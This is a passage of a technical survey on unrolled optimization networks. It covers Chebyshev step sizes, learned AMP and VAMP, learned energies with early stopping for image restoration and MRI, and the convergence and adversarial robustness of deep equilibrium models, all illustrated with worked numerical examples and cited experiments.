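Suppose the eigenvalues lie between 1 and 9 and the network has two layers. The best constant step is 0.2, which shrinks the error at both ends of the range to 0.8 of its size after one layer and 0.64 after two. The Chebyshev steps are about 0.128 and 0.460. At eigenvalue 1 they multiply the error by 0.872 and 0.540, for a product of 0.47. At eigenvalue 9 the factors are −0.150 and −3.14, and the product is again 0.47. At eigenvalue 5 the product is −0.47, and nowhere in the range is its magnitude larger.

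The second step alone therefore more than triples the error at eigenvalue 9. A gradient step is certain to lower f only if it is shorter than 2/9 (about 0.222), and the second step is twice that. The next table starts with an error of 1 in each of the two extreme directions and none in between.

| Step sizes, in order | f at the start | f after one step | f after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 5.00 | 3.20 | 2.05 |
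| 0.128, 0.460 | 5.00 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| 0.460, 0.128 | 5.00 | 44.64 | 1.11 |

In either order, the Chebyshev steps fail the descent test at one of the two layers, while the constant step passes at both but ends with a higher f. Every layer is still an exact gradient step on f, so a layer-by-layer descent test can reject a network that runs its source algorithm by construction. A fairer check for such a network compares f before and after a complete set of steps. Each pair of Chebyshev steps cuts f to at most 0.22 of its previous value, whatever the starting point.

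### How closely the trained steps match

Takabe and Wadayama compared trained steps with the formula on random problems with 300 unknowns and 1,200 measurements, whose eigenvalues lie roughly between 1 and 9. They trained networks of 6 and 15 layers to bring random starting points close to the solution, and ran five trials with different matrices and random seeds. When sorted by size, the trained steps agreed well across trials and were close to the Chebyshev steps, especially the smaller ones. The match was better with 15 layers than with 6.

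The problem determines the set of step sizes, but their zig-zag order comes from the training schedule. The order doesn't affect the final error, because the factors in the product can be multiplied in any order. Training added the layers one at a time, and the starting value of each new step influenced its final value. In a fuller paper, *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step* (2020), Takabe and Wadayama imitated this procedure to order the Chebyshev steps, and the result matched the trained steps of an 11-layer network in both size and order.

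The trained steps do not match the Chebyshev steps exactly. With six layers, the worst-case factor was 0.262 for the best constant step, 0.074 for the trained steps and 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps. Training minimized the average error, so the trained steps reduce error faster in the parts of the range where many eigenvalues lie and more slowly elsewhere. In the extreme case where the training data had only the eigenvalues 1 and 9, steps of 1 and 1/9 would remove the error completely in two layers, but they would multiply the error at eigenvalue 5 by about −1.8.

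The averaging also affects the continuation test. Takabe and Wadayama trained 15 steps and then applied them repeatedly. The trained network had a slightly lower error than the Chebyshev steps at iteration 15, but a higher error on longer runs. Both converged to the solution faster than the constant step, so the trained network passes the test.

In this case, a low enough training loss guarantees that repeating the trained steps converges from every starting point. Takabe and Wadayama prove that the worst-case factor is at most a constant times the square root of the expected training loss, provided that the starting points are equally likely to lie in any direction. Convergence follows when this bound is below 1. The proof requires a linear update, so that the average loss over random starting points reflects the error in every direction. Such a simple argument doesn't work for LISTA, because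 its thresholds make the update nonlinear.

The guarantee covers only the matrix used in training. In the two-layer example, repeating either the Chebyshev steps or the constant step of 0.2 diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 10. A network that passes the weight test can therefore still fail on a different problem.

The formula is also not optimal for other objectives. Kawamura and Takabe (2024), in *Accelerating Convergence of Stein Variational Gradient Descent via Deep Unfolding*, unrolled a method that moves a set of points until they match a target probability distribution. They trained ten free step sizes in one version and only the two ends of the range in the Chebyshev formula in the other. On a distribution with two peaks, the first version needed about 20 iterations and the second about 30 to reach the accuracy that a fixed step reached in about 200. The formula with trained endpoints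 therefore gave most of the improvement.

### Message passing turns recovery into denoising

Approximate message passing (AMP) recovers a sparse code z* from an input x = Dz* + noise, the same task LISTA performs when its training targets are true codes. An AMP iteration resembles an ISTA iteration, except that it adds a fraction of the previous iteration's residual, called the Onsager correction, to the current residual. If the dictionary D is large and has independent Gaussian entries, the correction makes the input to the thresholding step behave like the true code plus Gaussian noise of known size.

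Each iteration is then a denoising problem. If the distribution of the code's entries is known, the estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible true values weighted by their probability given the noisy value. Suppose one entry in ten is non-zero, the non-zero entries follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best denoiser then reduces a noisy value of 0.1, which is probably just noise, to about 0.002, but reduces 0.5 only to 0.495. Soft thresholding with a threshold of 0.1 would reduce them to 0 and 0.4.

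AMP can diverge when the dictionary departs even slightly from the Gaussian model, while vector AMP (VAMP) tolerates a much wider class of large random matrices. Borgerding, Schniter and Rangan (2016) unrolled both algorithms in *AMP-Inspired Deep Networks for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems*. A VAMP iteration has a linear stage and a shrinkage stage, each followed by a decoupling stage.

The linear stage combines the input with the current guess r̃, whose estimated error variance is σ̃²:

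z̃ = (DᵀD + cI)⁻¹(Dᵀx + c r̃), where c is the noise variance divided by σ̃²

A noisy input makes c large and gives the guess more weight. The resulting estimate would be the best possible if the code followed a Gaussian distribution centred on the guess.

Decoupling then removes the guess's own contribution from the result, so that the next stage doesn't count it as new evidence:

r = (z̃ − ν r̃)/(1 − ν)

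Here ν is the average change in an entry of z̃ per unit change in the corresponding entry of r̃. Suppose there is a single coefficient, the dictionary is the number 1, and an input of 1 and a guess of 2 are equally reliable. The linear stage averages them to 1.5. Half of any change in the guess passes through to this average, so ν = 0.5, and decoupling gives r = (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the value that the input alone indicates.

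The shrinkage stage applies a denoiser to each entry of r, which pulls small values towards zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged. The second decoupling removes the contribution of r from the denoised code to produce the guess for the next iteration.

### Trained VAMP returns to the prescribed values

Borgerding and colleagues tested whether a VAMP network could learn from examples the settings of matched VAMP, which is given the true noise level and the true distribution of the code's entries. Each example had 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, of which a tenth were non-zero on average, and the signal was 10,000 times as strong as the noise. They used one dictionary with independent Gaussian entries and two others with condition numbers of 15 and 100. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and a higher one makes recovery harder.

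The network learned the matrices in its linear stage, the assumed noise level and the denoiser's two parameters, which describe the variance and rarity of the non-zero entries. With all three dictionaries, the trained network's error was indistinguishable from that of matched VAMP at every layer. Borgerding and colleagues report that the learned parameters also "coincide almost perfectly" with the prescribed ones, although they give no figure for the remaining difference. Networks that could learn different matrices in each layer ended up with nearly the same matrices throughout.

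In this experiment, the linear stage's matrices were deliberately initialized at random values, so training had to find the prescribed matrices. In the 40-layer LISTA experiment by Ablin and colleagues, by contrast, the late layers may have kept their initial ISTA weights.

The training loss helps explain the match because it was the squared distance to the true code, which each stage of matched VAMP also minimizes under its assumptions. LISTA trained on true codes has a different target from its source algorithm, which converges to the Lasso solution.

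However, the two-number denoiser already had the right mathematical form for these codes. Borgerding and colleagues also tried a denoiser made of five straight segments, which did not have the distribution built in, and it performed just as well. That result concerns accuracy and does not establish that the parameters matched.

The accuracy of Borgerding and colleagues' learned AMP network is little evidence of how it works. The network replaced Dᵀ with a trained matrix of 125,000 entries. With the Gaussian dictionary and more than ten layers, the version with a separate matrix in each layer was as accurate as learned VAMP, and both came within 0.5 decibels of a bound that assumes the positions of the signal's non-zero entries are known. Yet Borgerding and colleagues write that it is unclear how to interpret learned AMP's parameters, even for a Gaussian dictionary. With the dictionary of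 condition number 15, plain AMP diverged but learned AMP did not. They conjecture that the trained matrix compensated for the unfavourable dictionary, which would be a useful departure from the source algorithm.

Learned AMP kept one important property of AMP. In a version with soft thresholding, the errors in the threshold's input at a middle layer still followed a Gaussian distribution, as they do in AMP but not in ISTA. A network can therefore keep the algorithm's statistical behaviour even when its matrices no longer have a clear interpretation.

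### A proof for learned denoisers

Borgerding and colleagues observed their match in experiments. Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for AMP in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*. They keep AMP's matrices and Onsager correction but replace the denoiser in each layer with a small neural network. The benchmark is Bayes AMP, which uses the posterior mean as its denoiser and so requires knowing the distribution of the code's entries. Earlier work had proved that, in the limit of large problems with Gaussian matrices, no algorithm in a broad class of first-order methods does better than Bayes AMP.

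The proof starts from the fact that, in a very large problem, every entry that reaches AMP's first denoiser is a true value plus Gaussian noise of the same variance. Training that layer to minimize squared error is therefore a regression with one input and one output, and its exact solution is the posterior mean. Karan and colleagues show that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network gets close to this solution. The small remaining error slightly changes the noise level in the next layer. They repeat the argument there and bound how the errors accumulate across layers.

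The theorem requires training the layers one after another, a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries, and a code whose entries are independent draws from one distribution satisfying mild smoothness conditions. Its bound is also weak when the noise is low, because it multiplies the error of learning a layer by a factor containing 1/σ⁷, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and raises that factor to a power that grows with depth. In the main experiment σ was about 0.0045, which makes 1/σ⁷ larger than 10¹⁶. The theorem identifies what training should converge to, but it does not explain why ordinary training came so close to it.

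That experiment again had 250 measurements, 500 unknowns and a tenth of the entries non-zero. After 15 layers, the trained network's relative error was −44.93 decibels, compared with −45.33 for Bayes AMP, which means its squared error was about 10% higher. Their errors were close at every layer, and plots of the learned denoisers had the same shape as the optimal ones. The weights of a small neural network have no counterparts in AMP, but the curve it computes can be compared with AMP's denoiser, so a form of the weight test is still possible. The learned denoisers also worked almost equally well with new random Gaussian dictionaries, which suggests that they had learned the distribution of the code rather than peculiarities of one matrix.

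When Karan and colleagues trained all layers at once, the network got stuck with poor denoisers, so they trained in stages instead. Borgerding and colleagues had the same problem with learned AMP and made the same change. Takabe and Wadayama also used staged training to learn step sizes. The good matches in this section therefore depend on the kind of staged training Chen and colleagues used for LISTA.

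### Where the match breaks

Bayes AMP is optimal only in the limit of large problems. Karan and colleagues trained the matrix Dᵀ as well as the denoisers on progressively smaller problems, always with twice as many unknowns as measurements. The trained network's error in decibels was better than Bayes AMP's by 7% with 200 measurements, 16% with 150 and 37% with 100. They interpret the learned matrix as a correction for finite problem size. No existing theory specifies this correction.

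Changing the kind of dictionary has a larger effect. On a dictionary with a condition number of 1,091, Bayes AMP diverged while the trained network succeeded. When Karan and colleagues gave Bayes AMP the network's learned matrix, it still did far worse than the network. The network's learned denoisers and matrix had adapted to each other, so an engineer could not use the matrix alone as an improved setting for the original algorithm.

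The match can also fail where the loss barely depends on the parameters. In a different task, recovering a vector from a noisy matrix of the pairwise products of its entries, the early layers' estimates contained almost no information about the answer. The learned denoisers in those layers had completely different shapes from the optimal ones but the same error, so comparing only the errors would have missed the difference. The shapes agreed from around the tenth layer, when the estimates became informative.

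Correlated data also cause trouble, because treating dependent entries of the code separately discards information. In a version of the matrix task with ten unknowns drawn from a mixture of two correlated Gaussian distributions, Bayes AMP had a relative error of 1.88, worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. A network whose denoisers processed all ten entries together reached 0.69. Borgerding and colleagues also note that the best linear stage for correlated signals depends on correlations that may be unknown, and they allow two unconstrained matrices in that stage. This version outperformed LISTA on two wireless communication problems, but they do not report whether its matrices matched any prescribed values.

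### Limited freedom and a known optimum

Trained gradient descent and trained VAMP both leave training little freedom to change the calculation. Gradient descent has one free number per layer. The linear stage of learned VAMP has about 188,000 parameters, but they only describe a dictionary and a noise level within a fixed formula. Each of Karan and colleagues' denoisers has about 10,000, but these describe a single curve for each noise level. Learned AMP has a free matrix in place of Dᵀ, so it no longer has a clear interpretation.

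The algorithm also has settings known to be optimal for a criterion close to the training loss. Chebyshev steps minimize the worst-case error and training minimizes the average error, so the two nearly agree. Matched VAMP and Bayes AMP minimize the same expected squared error as training if their assumptions about the data hold. When those assumptions fail, the prescribed settings are no longer the best, and effective training can reduce the error by moving away from them.

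Some of the training is also unnecessary when the optimum is known. An engineer who knows the smallest and largest eigenvalues can compute Chebyshev steps directly, and one who knows the dictionary can fix the matrices in VAMP and train only the noise level and the denoisers. Training is still useful for what the engineer does not know, such as the distribution of the codes.

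## Learned energies: exact gradient steps that do not reach the minimum

Networks that restore images often learn the objective itself, along with the settings of the solver. The objective, which this field calls an energy, has two parts:

E(z) = D(z, x) + R(z)

The data fit D is small when the candidate image z agrees with the measurement x, and its form follows from the physics of the camera or scanner. The regularizer R is small when z looks like a plausible image, and is learned in training. Each layer takes one gradient step on E, so the network passes the weight test whatever energy it learns. The other tests can use the learned energy as the source objective.

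Engineers can train R in two ways. Bilevel learning finds the exact minimizer of E for every training input, compares it with the clean image, and adjusts R to bring the two closer. Unrolling replaces the exact minimizer with the result of a fixed number of gradient steps. In *Learning Variational Models with Unrolling and Bilevel Optimization*, Brauer, Breustedt and colleagues (2023) explain that unrolling is easier because it needs only the derivative of a short calculation, while bilevel learning needs the derivative of the minimizer with respect to the parameters of R, which takes a lot of computation and may not exist. Bilevel learning is still used, and a comparative study, *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025), includes two versions of it.

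### An energy with one trainable number

Suppose a clean signal is a single number with mean zero and variance 0.8, and the input x is that number plus noise of variance 0.2. If the output is a multiple of x, the best multiple is 0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.16. Take the energy

E(z) = ½(z − x)² + ½r²z²

where r is the only trainable number. Its gradient is (1 + r²)z − x and its minimizer is x/(1 + r²). Two gradient steps of size 0.6 from zero lead first to 0.6x and then to (0.84 − 0.36r²)x. Training can make this equal to 0.8x by setting r² to about 0.11. But the minimizer of the resulting energy is 0.9x, so further steps lower the energy and make the estimate worse:

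| Steps | Output | Energy when x = 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.6x | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 (as trained) | 0.8x | 0.056 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.867x | 0.051 | 0.164 |
| Many | 0.9x | 0.050 | 0.170 |

The network passes the weight test and the descent test. It fails the solution test because it outputs 0.8x instead of 0.9x, and it fails the continuation test because running it for more steps increases the error.

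Bilevel learning would set r² to 0.25, which puts the minimizer itself at 0.8x. If the signal and noise are Gaussian, 0.25 is also the noise variance divided by the signal variance. Reading the unrolled network's 0.11 as this ratio would give a signal variance of 1.8, when the true value is 0.8. The learned value also depends on the solver. With two steps of size 1, training would set r² to 0.2 and the output would still be 0.8x.

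In the extreme case of a network with a single step, the output is 0.6x for every value of r, so the training loss does not depend on r and training leaves r at its initial value. The layer is an exact gradient step on an arbitrary energy.

### When unrolling beats the exact minimum

Brauer and colleagues solved a larger version of this problem exactly. The signal has n entries, and the regularizer is ½‖Rz‖², where R is now a trainable matrix with k rows. The exact minimizer and the unrolled network both multiply the input by a matrix, so each method can be described by a set of directions and the factor by which it scales the input along each direction.

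Exact minimization multiplies each direction by a factor above 0 and at most 1. A regularizer matrix with k rows can act on at most k directions, so at least n − k directions keep a factor of exactly 1. An unrolled network that starts from zero and takes N steps of size ω stops before reaching the minimum, so it multiplies those directions by 1 − (1 − ω)ᴺ instead. A well-chosen step size therefore suppresses noise in directions that the regularizer does not act on.

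Two noisy measurements of the same number show the benefit. The number has a mean square of 1, each measurement has noise variance 1, and R has one row. The difference between the measurements is pure noise, so bilevel learning uses that row to suppress it. This leaves the average unchanged, and the total squared error stays just above 1 because removing the difference completely would require infinite weights. An unrolled network with two steps of the best size removes the difference completely and multiplies the average by 2/3, for a total squared error of 0.67.

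However, it removes the difference because of its step size. The minimizer of the learned energy keeps about a fifth of the difference. The first step moves away from zero, and the second overshoots the minimizer and lands exactly back on zero. Further steps would alternate between these two points.

The advantage depends on a restricted regularizer. If R has as many rows as the signal has entries, exact minimization can match the best linear estimate or come arbitrarily close. This is why both methods reach 0.16 in the one-number example.

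Brauer and colleagues also prove that odd and even depths allow different outputs. In the one-number example, two steps of size 0.6 can produce any multiple of x up to 0.84, including negative ones, while three steps can produce any multiple from 0.45 upwards. When r is large, each step overshoots the minimum, so the sign of the output depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

With three steps, two different energies produce 0.8x, the most accurate output that is a multiple of x. One has r² = 0.23 and its minimizer at 0.81x. The other has r² = 2.77 and its minimizer at 0.27x, and its network moves from zero to 0.6x, then −0.16x, then 0.8x. Each step raises the energy, and further steps diverge. This second network passes the weight test but fails the other three tests.

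Training rarely seems to find such solutions. Brauer and colleagues saw no difference between odd and even depths in an experiment on noisy speech. They suggest that the unusual solutions for odd depths lie in minima of the training loss too narrow for ordinary training to reach.

The step size matters far more than the depth. For even depths, the two affect the set of possible outputs only through (1 − ω)ᴺ, so four steps of about 0.37 can produce the same outputs as two steps of 0.6. With the optimal step size, the lowest achievable error is the same at every even depth. Depth matters when the step size is fixed. In the speech experiment, the error with fixed step sizes fell and then rose as the network got deeper, while the error with learned step sizes levelled off. The rise occurs because a deeper network with fixed steps comes closer to the exact minimum and loses the benefit of stopping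 short. The formulas predict the same rise, so insufficient training is not the cause.

### Solving the learned problem to the end

In these examples the difference between the network and its minimizer is easy to calculate. Brauer and Lorenz (2023), in *Asymptotic analysis and truncated backpropagation for the unrolled primal-dual algorithm*, measured it on a practical task, restoring speech after rounding to 16 levels. The objective was the sum of the absolute values of Ky, where y is the restored signal and K is a trainable matrix, and each value of y had to stay within its rounding interval. They kept the solver's step sizes within the range that guarantees convergence to a minimizer, so any loss of quality on a long run would come from the learned objective.

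Brauer and Lorenz ran each trained network for as many iterations as in training, and then for 100,000 iterations, which solves the problem almost exactly. For networks trained with 30, 80 and 1,000 iterations, the error reached a minimum at the number used in training. Networks trained with 30 iterations had a low error at 30, but their error rose the most when the run continued. Brauer and Lorenz call this "overfitting to the number of iterations" and conclude that a network trained with few iterations tends to lose its interpretation in terms of the objective.

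Training with about 1,000 iterations largely restored that interpretation. It also gave the lowest errors overall, both at the training length and near the exact solution. Computing derivatives through only 30 backward steps made this training practical by more than halving the computation. However, these networks converge slowly, so they lose much of the speed that engineers unroll algorithms to gain.

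### Variational networks for MRI

An MRI scanner measures the Fourier coefficients of an image, and skipping most of them shortens the scan. *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data* (Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues, 2017) unrolls ten gradient steps to reconstruct the image from the coefficients that were measured. Its Fields of Experts regularizer applies a set of small filters to the image and sums a potential function over all the filter responses, where the potential sets the penalty for each size of response. Each layer convolves the image with the filters, applies the derivative of the potential as its activation function, and convolves the result with the same filters rotated by 180 degrees. Each layer also takes a step towards the measured data.

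Every layer has its own 48 pairs of filters, its own potentials and its own data weight, for a total of 131,050 parameters. Each layer therefore takes a gradient step on its own energy, and the network as a whole does not minimize any of the ten energies. LISTA's falling thresholds had a similar effect, but they changed only the penalty between successive objectives, whereas the whole regularizer can change between these layers.

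On one type of knee scan with a quarter of the usual measurements, the network's mean squared error was 1.65, compared with 2.38 for a conventional method with a hand-designed regularizer. The network took 0.193 seconds per image slice instead of 11.73. But the images did not improve steadily from layer to layer. Hammernik and colleagues observed alternating smoothing and sharpening, which they attribute to a training loss that covers only the final output. They write that they could have trained for steady progress, but that this would have made the network less flexible.

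That trade-off may not hold in general. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*, compared the two kinds of loss on networks with a neural network inside each step. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error. In a 30-step network with the loss on the last step only, the estimates barely improved over the first 20 steps. A loss on every step made the estimates improve steadily and raised the final quality, from 31.31 to 34.05 decibels in one setting. These networks have no energy, so improvement here means getting closer to the true image.

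Later MRI networks have moved further from gradient descent on an energy. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) reports that replacing the filters with a U-Net, a larger image-processing network, can improve performance. The output of an unconstrained U-Net is generally not the gradient of any function, so such a layer fails even the weight test.

### Training the stopping time

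If every layer shares one energy, running the network past its last trained layer is a well-defined experiment. Effland, Kobler and colleagues (2019), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Early Stopping Variational Methods for Image Restoration*, trained such networks to remove noise or blur. They treated the layers as short steps along a gradient flow, the continuous path that always follows the steepest descent of the energy. They learned the filters, the potentials and the stopping time T, which is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

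Training always produced a finite stopping time T, even without an upper limit. If the minimum of the energy were the best image, training would have made T as large as possible. For denoising with 20 steps, T was 1.08, which gave an average of 28.72 decibels on 68 test images. For deblurring, T was about 20 times as long. Running the flow for too long smoothed away local patterns in the denoised images and caused ringing artifacts in the deblurred ones, which grew stronger the longer the flow continued.

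A denoising network starts at the noisy image, so extra steps remove detail along with the remaining noise. This differs from the one-number example, where the network starts at zero and extra steps let noise back in.

A hand-designed energy behaves the same way. When Effland and colleagues minimized a classical energy that favours images with few edges, image quality peaked after a finite number of iterations for every strength of the regularizer. The best combination of strength and iteration count stopped after 26 iterations. They explain the peak as a balance between two errors. Early in the run the solver is still far from the minimum, and later it comes close to the minimum of an energy that describes real images poorly.

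The score of 28.72 decibels was on par with that of an earlier method that fully minimized its own learned energy, though the unrolled method was much faster. Stopping early therefore does not necessarily give better images than fully minimizing an energy designed for that purpose. This agrees with the one-number example, where each way of training is best when the solver is run as it was in training.

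Kobler, Effland and colleagues (2020), in *Total Deep Variation*, repeated the experiment with a much more expressive regularizer, a convolutional neural network with 387,394 parameters. Ten steps on this energy gave 29.37 decibels on the same 68 images at a similar noise level, compared with 29.38 for a network with 53.5 million parameters. Requiring every layer to follow the gradient of one energy thus barely reduced accuracy. Even with this better regularizer, however, the quality of all 68 images still peaked close to the same learned stopping time, 0.172, and further steps made the images too smooth.

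### Reading the filters and potentials

The trained filters and potentials are much easier to inspect than the weights of a generic network. Hammernik and colleagues found filters that detect edges and other changes in brightness at various scales and orientations. Some potentials were close to the absolute value used in the Lasso, and others had shapes that researchers associate with image sharpening. These observations describe how a layer changes an image.

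Effland and colleagues made this more precise by searching for patterns that the regularizer leaves unchanged except for their contrast. One denoising step, without the data fit, multiplied the contrast of these patterns by between 0.368 and 0.999. The step weakened noise-like patterns most and left simple shapes almost intact. For deblurring, the range was 0.992 to 1.030, so the regularizer could also increase contrast. But these factors apply to a single step, and the image changes between steps.

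The filters for denoising and deblurring were nearly identical, but training for deblurring started from the denoising filters, so they may have stayed close to their initial values. Their similarity therefore may not mean that both tasks depend on the same features of natural images. The potentials differed clearly between the tasks.

We also cannot use the learned energy E to find the most probable image. In the usual statistical interpretation, the regularizer is the negative logarithm of an image's probability before any measurement, and the minimizer of E is the most probable image given the data. But training never evaluates the minimizer, and the experiments show that the minimizer can be a worse reconstruction than the network's output. The learned regularizer can also compensate for the step size and number of steps, as in the one-number example, so it depends on the solver as well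 as the images.

Even so, a learned energy can remain useful with a different solver. Kobler and colleagues used their denoising regularizer, without further training, to reconstruct a CT image and an MRI image from incomplete measurements. They replaced the ten steps with 1,000 steps of a faster descent method. This suppressed most artifacts, although the MRI image lost some detail in the bone.

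The weight of the data fit had to be set by hand for each task, which can partly compensate for an unsuitable minimum. In the one-number example, multiplying the data fit by 0.44 would move the minimizer from 0.9x to the ideal 0.8x. The demonstration covers only one CT image and one MRI slice, but it suggests that the regularizer had learned something about images in general, although the balance between regularizer and data did not transfer.

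### Early stopping as the source algorithm

The solution and continuation tests are arguably the wrong standard for these networks, because stopping gradient descent early is itself an established algorithm. Brauer and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the data fit alone is the Landweber method, which, with a suitable stopping rule, is a proven way to solve problems where noise would ruin the exact solution.

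Suppose the scanner shrinks one component of the image to a tenth of its size before noise enters. An exact solution multiplies that component by ten to recover it, which also multiplies its noise by ten. Ten Landweber steps of size 1, starting from zero, recover only about 10% of the component but multiply its noise by only 0.96. The first step fully recovers any component that the scanner does not shrink. The number of steps thus determines how much of each component the method recovers, and simple formulas describe this effect.

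Learned energies permit a similar analysis, although the formulas are more complicated. Effland and colleagues derived a condition that the best stopping time must satisfy, and on test images the error was lowest at the time that met this condition. Retuning only the stopping time also adapted a trained denoiser to other noise levels. At 1.5 times the original noise, the retuned denoiser reached 26.95 dB, the same as a network with all its parameters retrained. Retuning worked less well for stronger blur, where it reached 26.71 dB, compared with 27.13 dB for full retraining.

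Kobler and colleagues proved bounds on how much the output of the stopped network can change when the noise or the trained parameters change. The proofs follow the path step by step and do not assume that it reaches a minimum. In denoising experiments, the bound for changes in the noise was only slightly above the measured differences. For changes of up to 10% in the parameters, the bound was about four times the average difference. The bounds hold with a chosen probability, and only for inputs that resemble the training data.

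If the source algorithm is "gradient descent on E, stopped at time T", these networks still run it. But its guarantees apply to the path that the descent follows, so the solver and the stopping time are part of the model. In the one-number example, two steps of 0.6 give 0.8x, while four steps of 0.3 give 0.72x on the same energy and over the same total time. The choice of solver matters less when the steps are finer. When Effland and colleagues retrained their networks with up to 50 steps, the stopping time and the filters settled, and two different numerical schemes performed about equally well. An engineer can then change the solver, as long as the network stops at the same point on the path.

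## Deep equilibrium models: does the network reach its fixed point?

Networks with learned energies worked best when stopped after a particular number of steps, which made that number part of the model. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is meant to remove this dependence by outputting the fixed point of a single layer. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced the design for language modelling in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), after observing that the hidden state of a deep network tends to settle as depth grows if every layer has the same weights.

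### A network defined by an equation

For an input x and a layer f with trained parameters θ, the output of a DEQ is the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

Several solvers can be used to find z*. The simplest feeds the layer's output back into the layer until the output stops changing. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which uses earlier steps to estimate how the residual f(z, x) − z changes with z, then moves to the z where the residual should be zero according to that estimate. Later models often use Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to choose the next one.

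A layer whose state is a single number shows how plain iteration and Broyden's method differ. Let f(z, x) = wz + x, with w = 0.5 and x = 1, so that the fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Applying the layer repeatedly from z = 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, halving the remaining error each time. Broyden's method also moves to 1 first. The residual, f(z, x) − z, is 1 at z = 0 and 0.5 at z = 1. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at z = 2, so the method's second step lands exactly on the fixed point.

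The fixed-point equation defines the output, so the choice of solver should affect only how long the computation takes. Bai and colleagues call the output "agnostic" to this choice. If that holds in practice, a DEQ passes the continuation test, because running the solver for longer or replacing it leads to the same state. It also passes part of the solution test, since its output is the fixed point of its own trained layer, but that fixed point need not minimize any objective. DEQ language models have no source objective, while DEQs for imaging take their layer from an optimization algorithm.

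Training uses the equation as well. Ordinary training works backwards through every step of a calculation, so it has to store every intermediate state. Implicit differentiation instead asks how z* must move to keep satisfying the equation when θ changes, which gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input state. J and ∂f/∂θ are both evaluated at z*, so the memory required does not grow with the number of solver steps. On the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles, a DEQ of Bai and colleagues needed 2.7 GB for training, compared with 8.5 GB for a 16-layer transformer of similar size. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 24.2, compared with 24.3 for the transformer. However, DEQs were slower. One took 2.82 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer.

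The formula is correct only at the fixed point. In the one-number example, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to w is z*/(1 − w), which is 4. If plain repetition stops after two steps, the state is 1.5 and the formula gives 3, but the two-step output is 1 + w, whose derivative is 1. A solver that stops too early therefore returns the wrong state, and training uses a gradient that is correct for neither the network that ran nor the equilibrium.

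### Fixed points that become harder to find

Bai and colleagues noticed that the number of Broyden iterations gradually increased during training. They suggested that training may enlarge the Jacobian, which makes the fixed point harder to find. In the example, the Jacobian is w. Applying the layer repeatedly takes 10 steps to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value when w is 0.5, and 66 steps when w is 0.9. At w = 1, there is no fixed point for any non-zero input. The usual training loss has no term that keeps the Jacobian small.

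In their experiments, the solver still almost always converged, and did so more efficiently than plain repetition of a transformer layer, which tended to oscillate around the fixed point after 12 epochs of training. When using the trained model, they relaxed the solver's tolerance by a factor of 1,000 compared with training. A limit of 30 Broyden iterations was enough for competitive results, although performance fell quickly once the tolerance became too loose. An ordinary DEQ is not guaranteed to converge on each new input, as Sato (2026) notes in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, though some designs enforce convergence.

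Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found models that no longer reached their fixed point. The models had about 10 million parameters and classified the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. They were trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to make them fail. Yang and colleagues measured convergence by dividing the size of the residual by the size of the layer's output.

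In a model trained by implicit differentiation with 8 forward and 7 backward solver iterations, this relative error stayed above 0.75 at every step. One more pass through the layer would have changed the state by an amount comparable to its own size, so the output was far from a fixed point. Penalizing large Jacobians more heavily did not help, but training with 18 forward and 20 backward iterations restored convergence to a fixed point.

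How the gradients were computed also mattered. Yang and colleagues trained another model with the same 8 and 7 iterations, but differentiated through a few passes of the layer after the solver had finished. Its relative error fell to 0.04. This approximate gradient is known to discourage large Jacobians, which may explain why so few iterations were enough.

### Why an unconverged model looks robust

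A standard attack on an image classifier computes how the loss changes with each pixel, alters the pixels slightly to increase the loss, and repeats. For a DEQ, the usual way to compute this gradient is implicit differentiation. If the solver has not converged, the formula no longer describes the network's real response to the pixels, and the attack moves in an unhelpful direction. The model with 8 and 7 iterations demonstrates the effect clearly:

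| Attack on the unconverged model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| 10 steps, implicit differentiation | 79.97% |
| 1,000 steps, implicit differentiation | 80.10% |
| 10 steps, gradient through actual passes of the layer | 37.07% |
| 1,000 steps, gradient through actual passes of the layer | 36.39% |
| Square, an attack that needs no gradient | 5.95% |

Accuracy rose under the gradient-based attack, which would not happen if the attack were working. The Square attack needs no gradient through the equilibrium because it only compares the model's outputs for different inputs, and it defeated the model almost completely. The model therefore scored well under the first attack because the gradient was faulty.

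Even when a deep equilibrium model reaches its fixed point, an attack based on implicit differentiation doesn't target the intermediate states, because implicit differentiation ignores them. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with 50 forward and 50 backward iterations. One of its intermediate states classified 86.98% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.25% under an attack on the final state. Its accuracy fell to 12.44% when they attacked the intermediate states instead.

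The final state of the same model classified only 73.51% of unaltered images correctly. Continuing towards the equilibrium therefore lowered accuracy on these images by more than 13 percentage points, even though the solver was working as intended. Training minimized the loss on altered images, where the final state did better once the attacks were strong enough.

### Overfitting to the number of iterations

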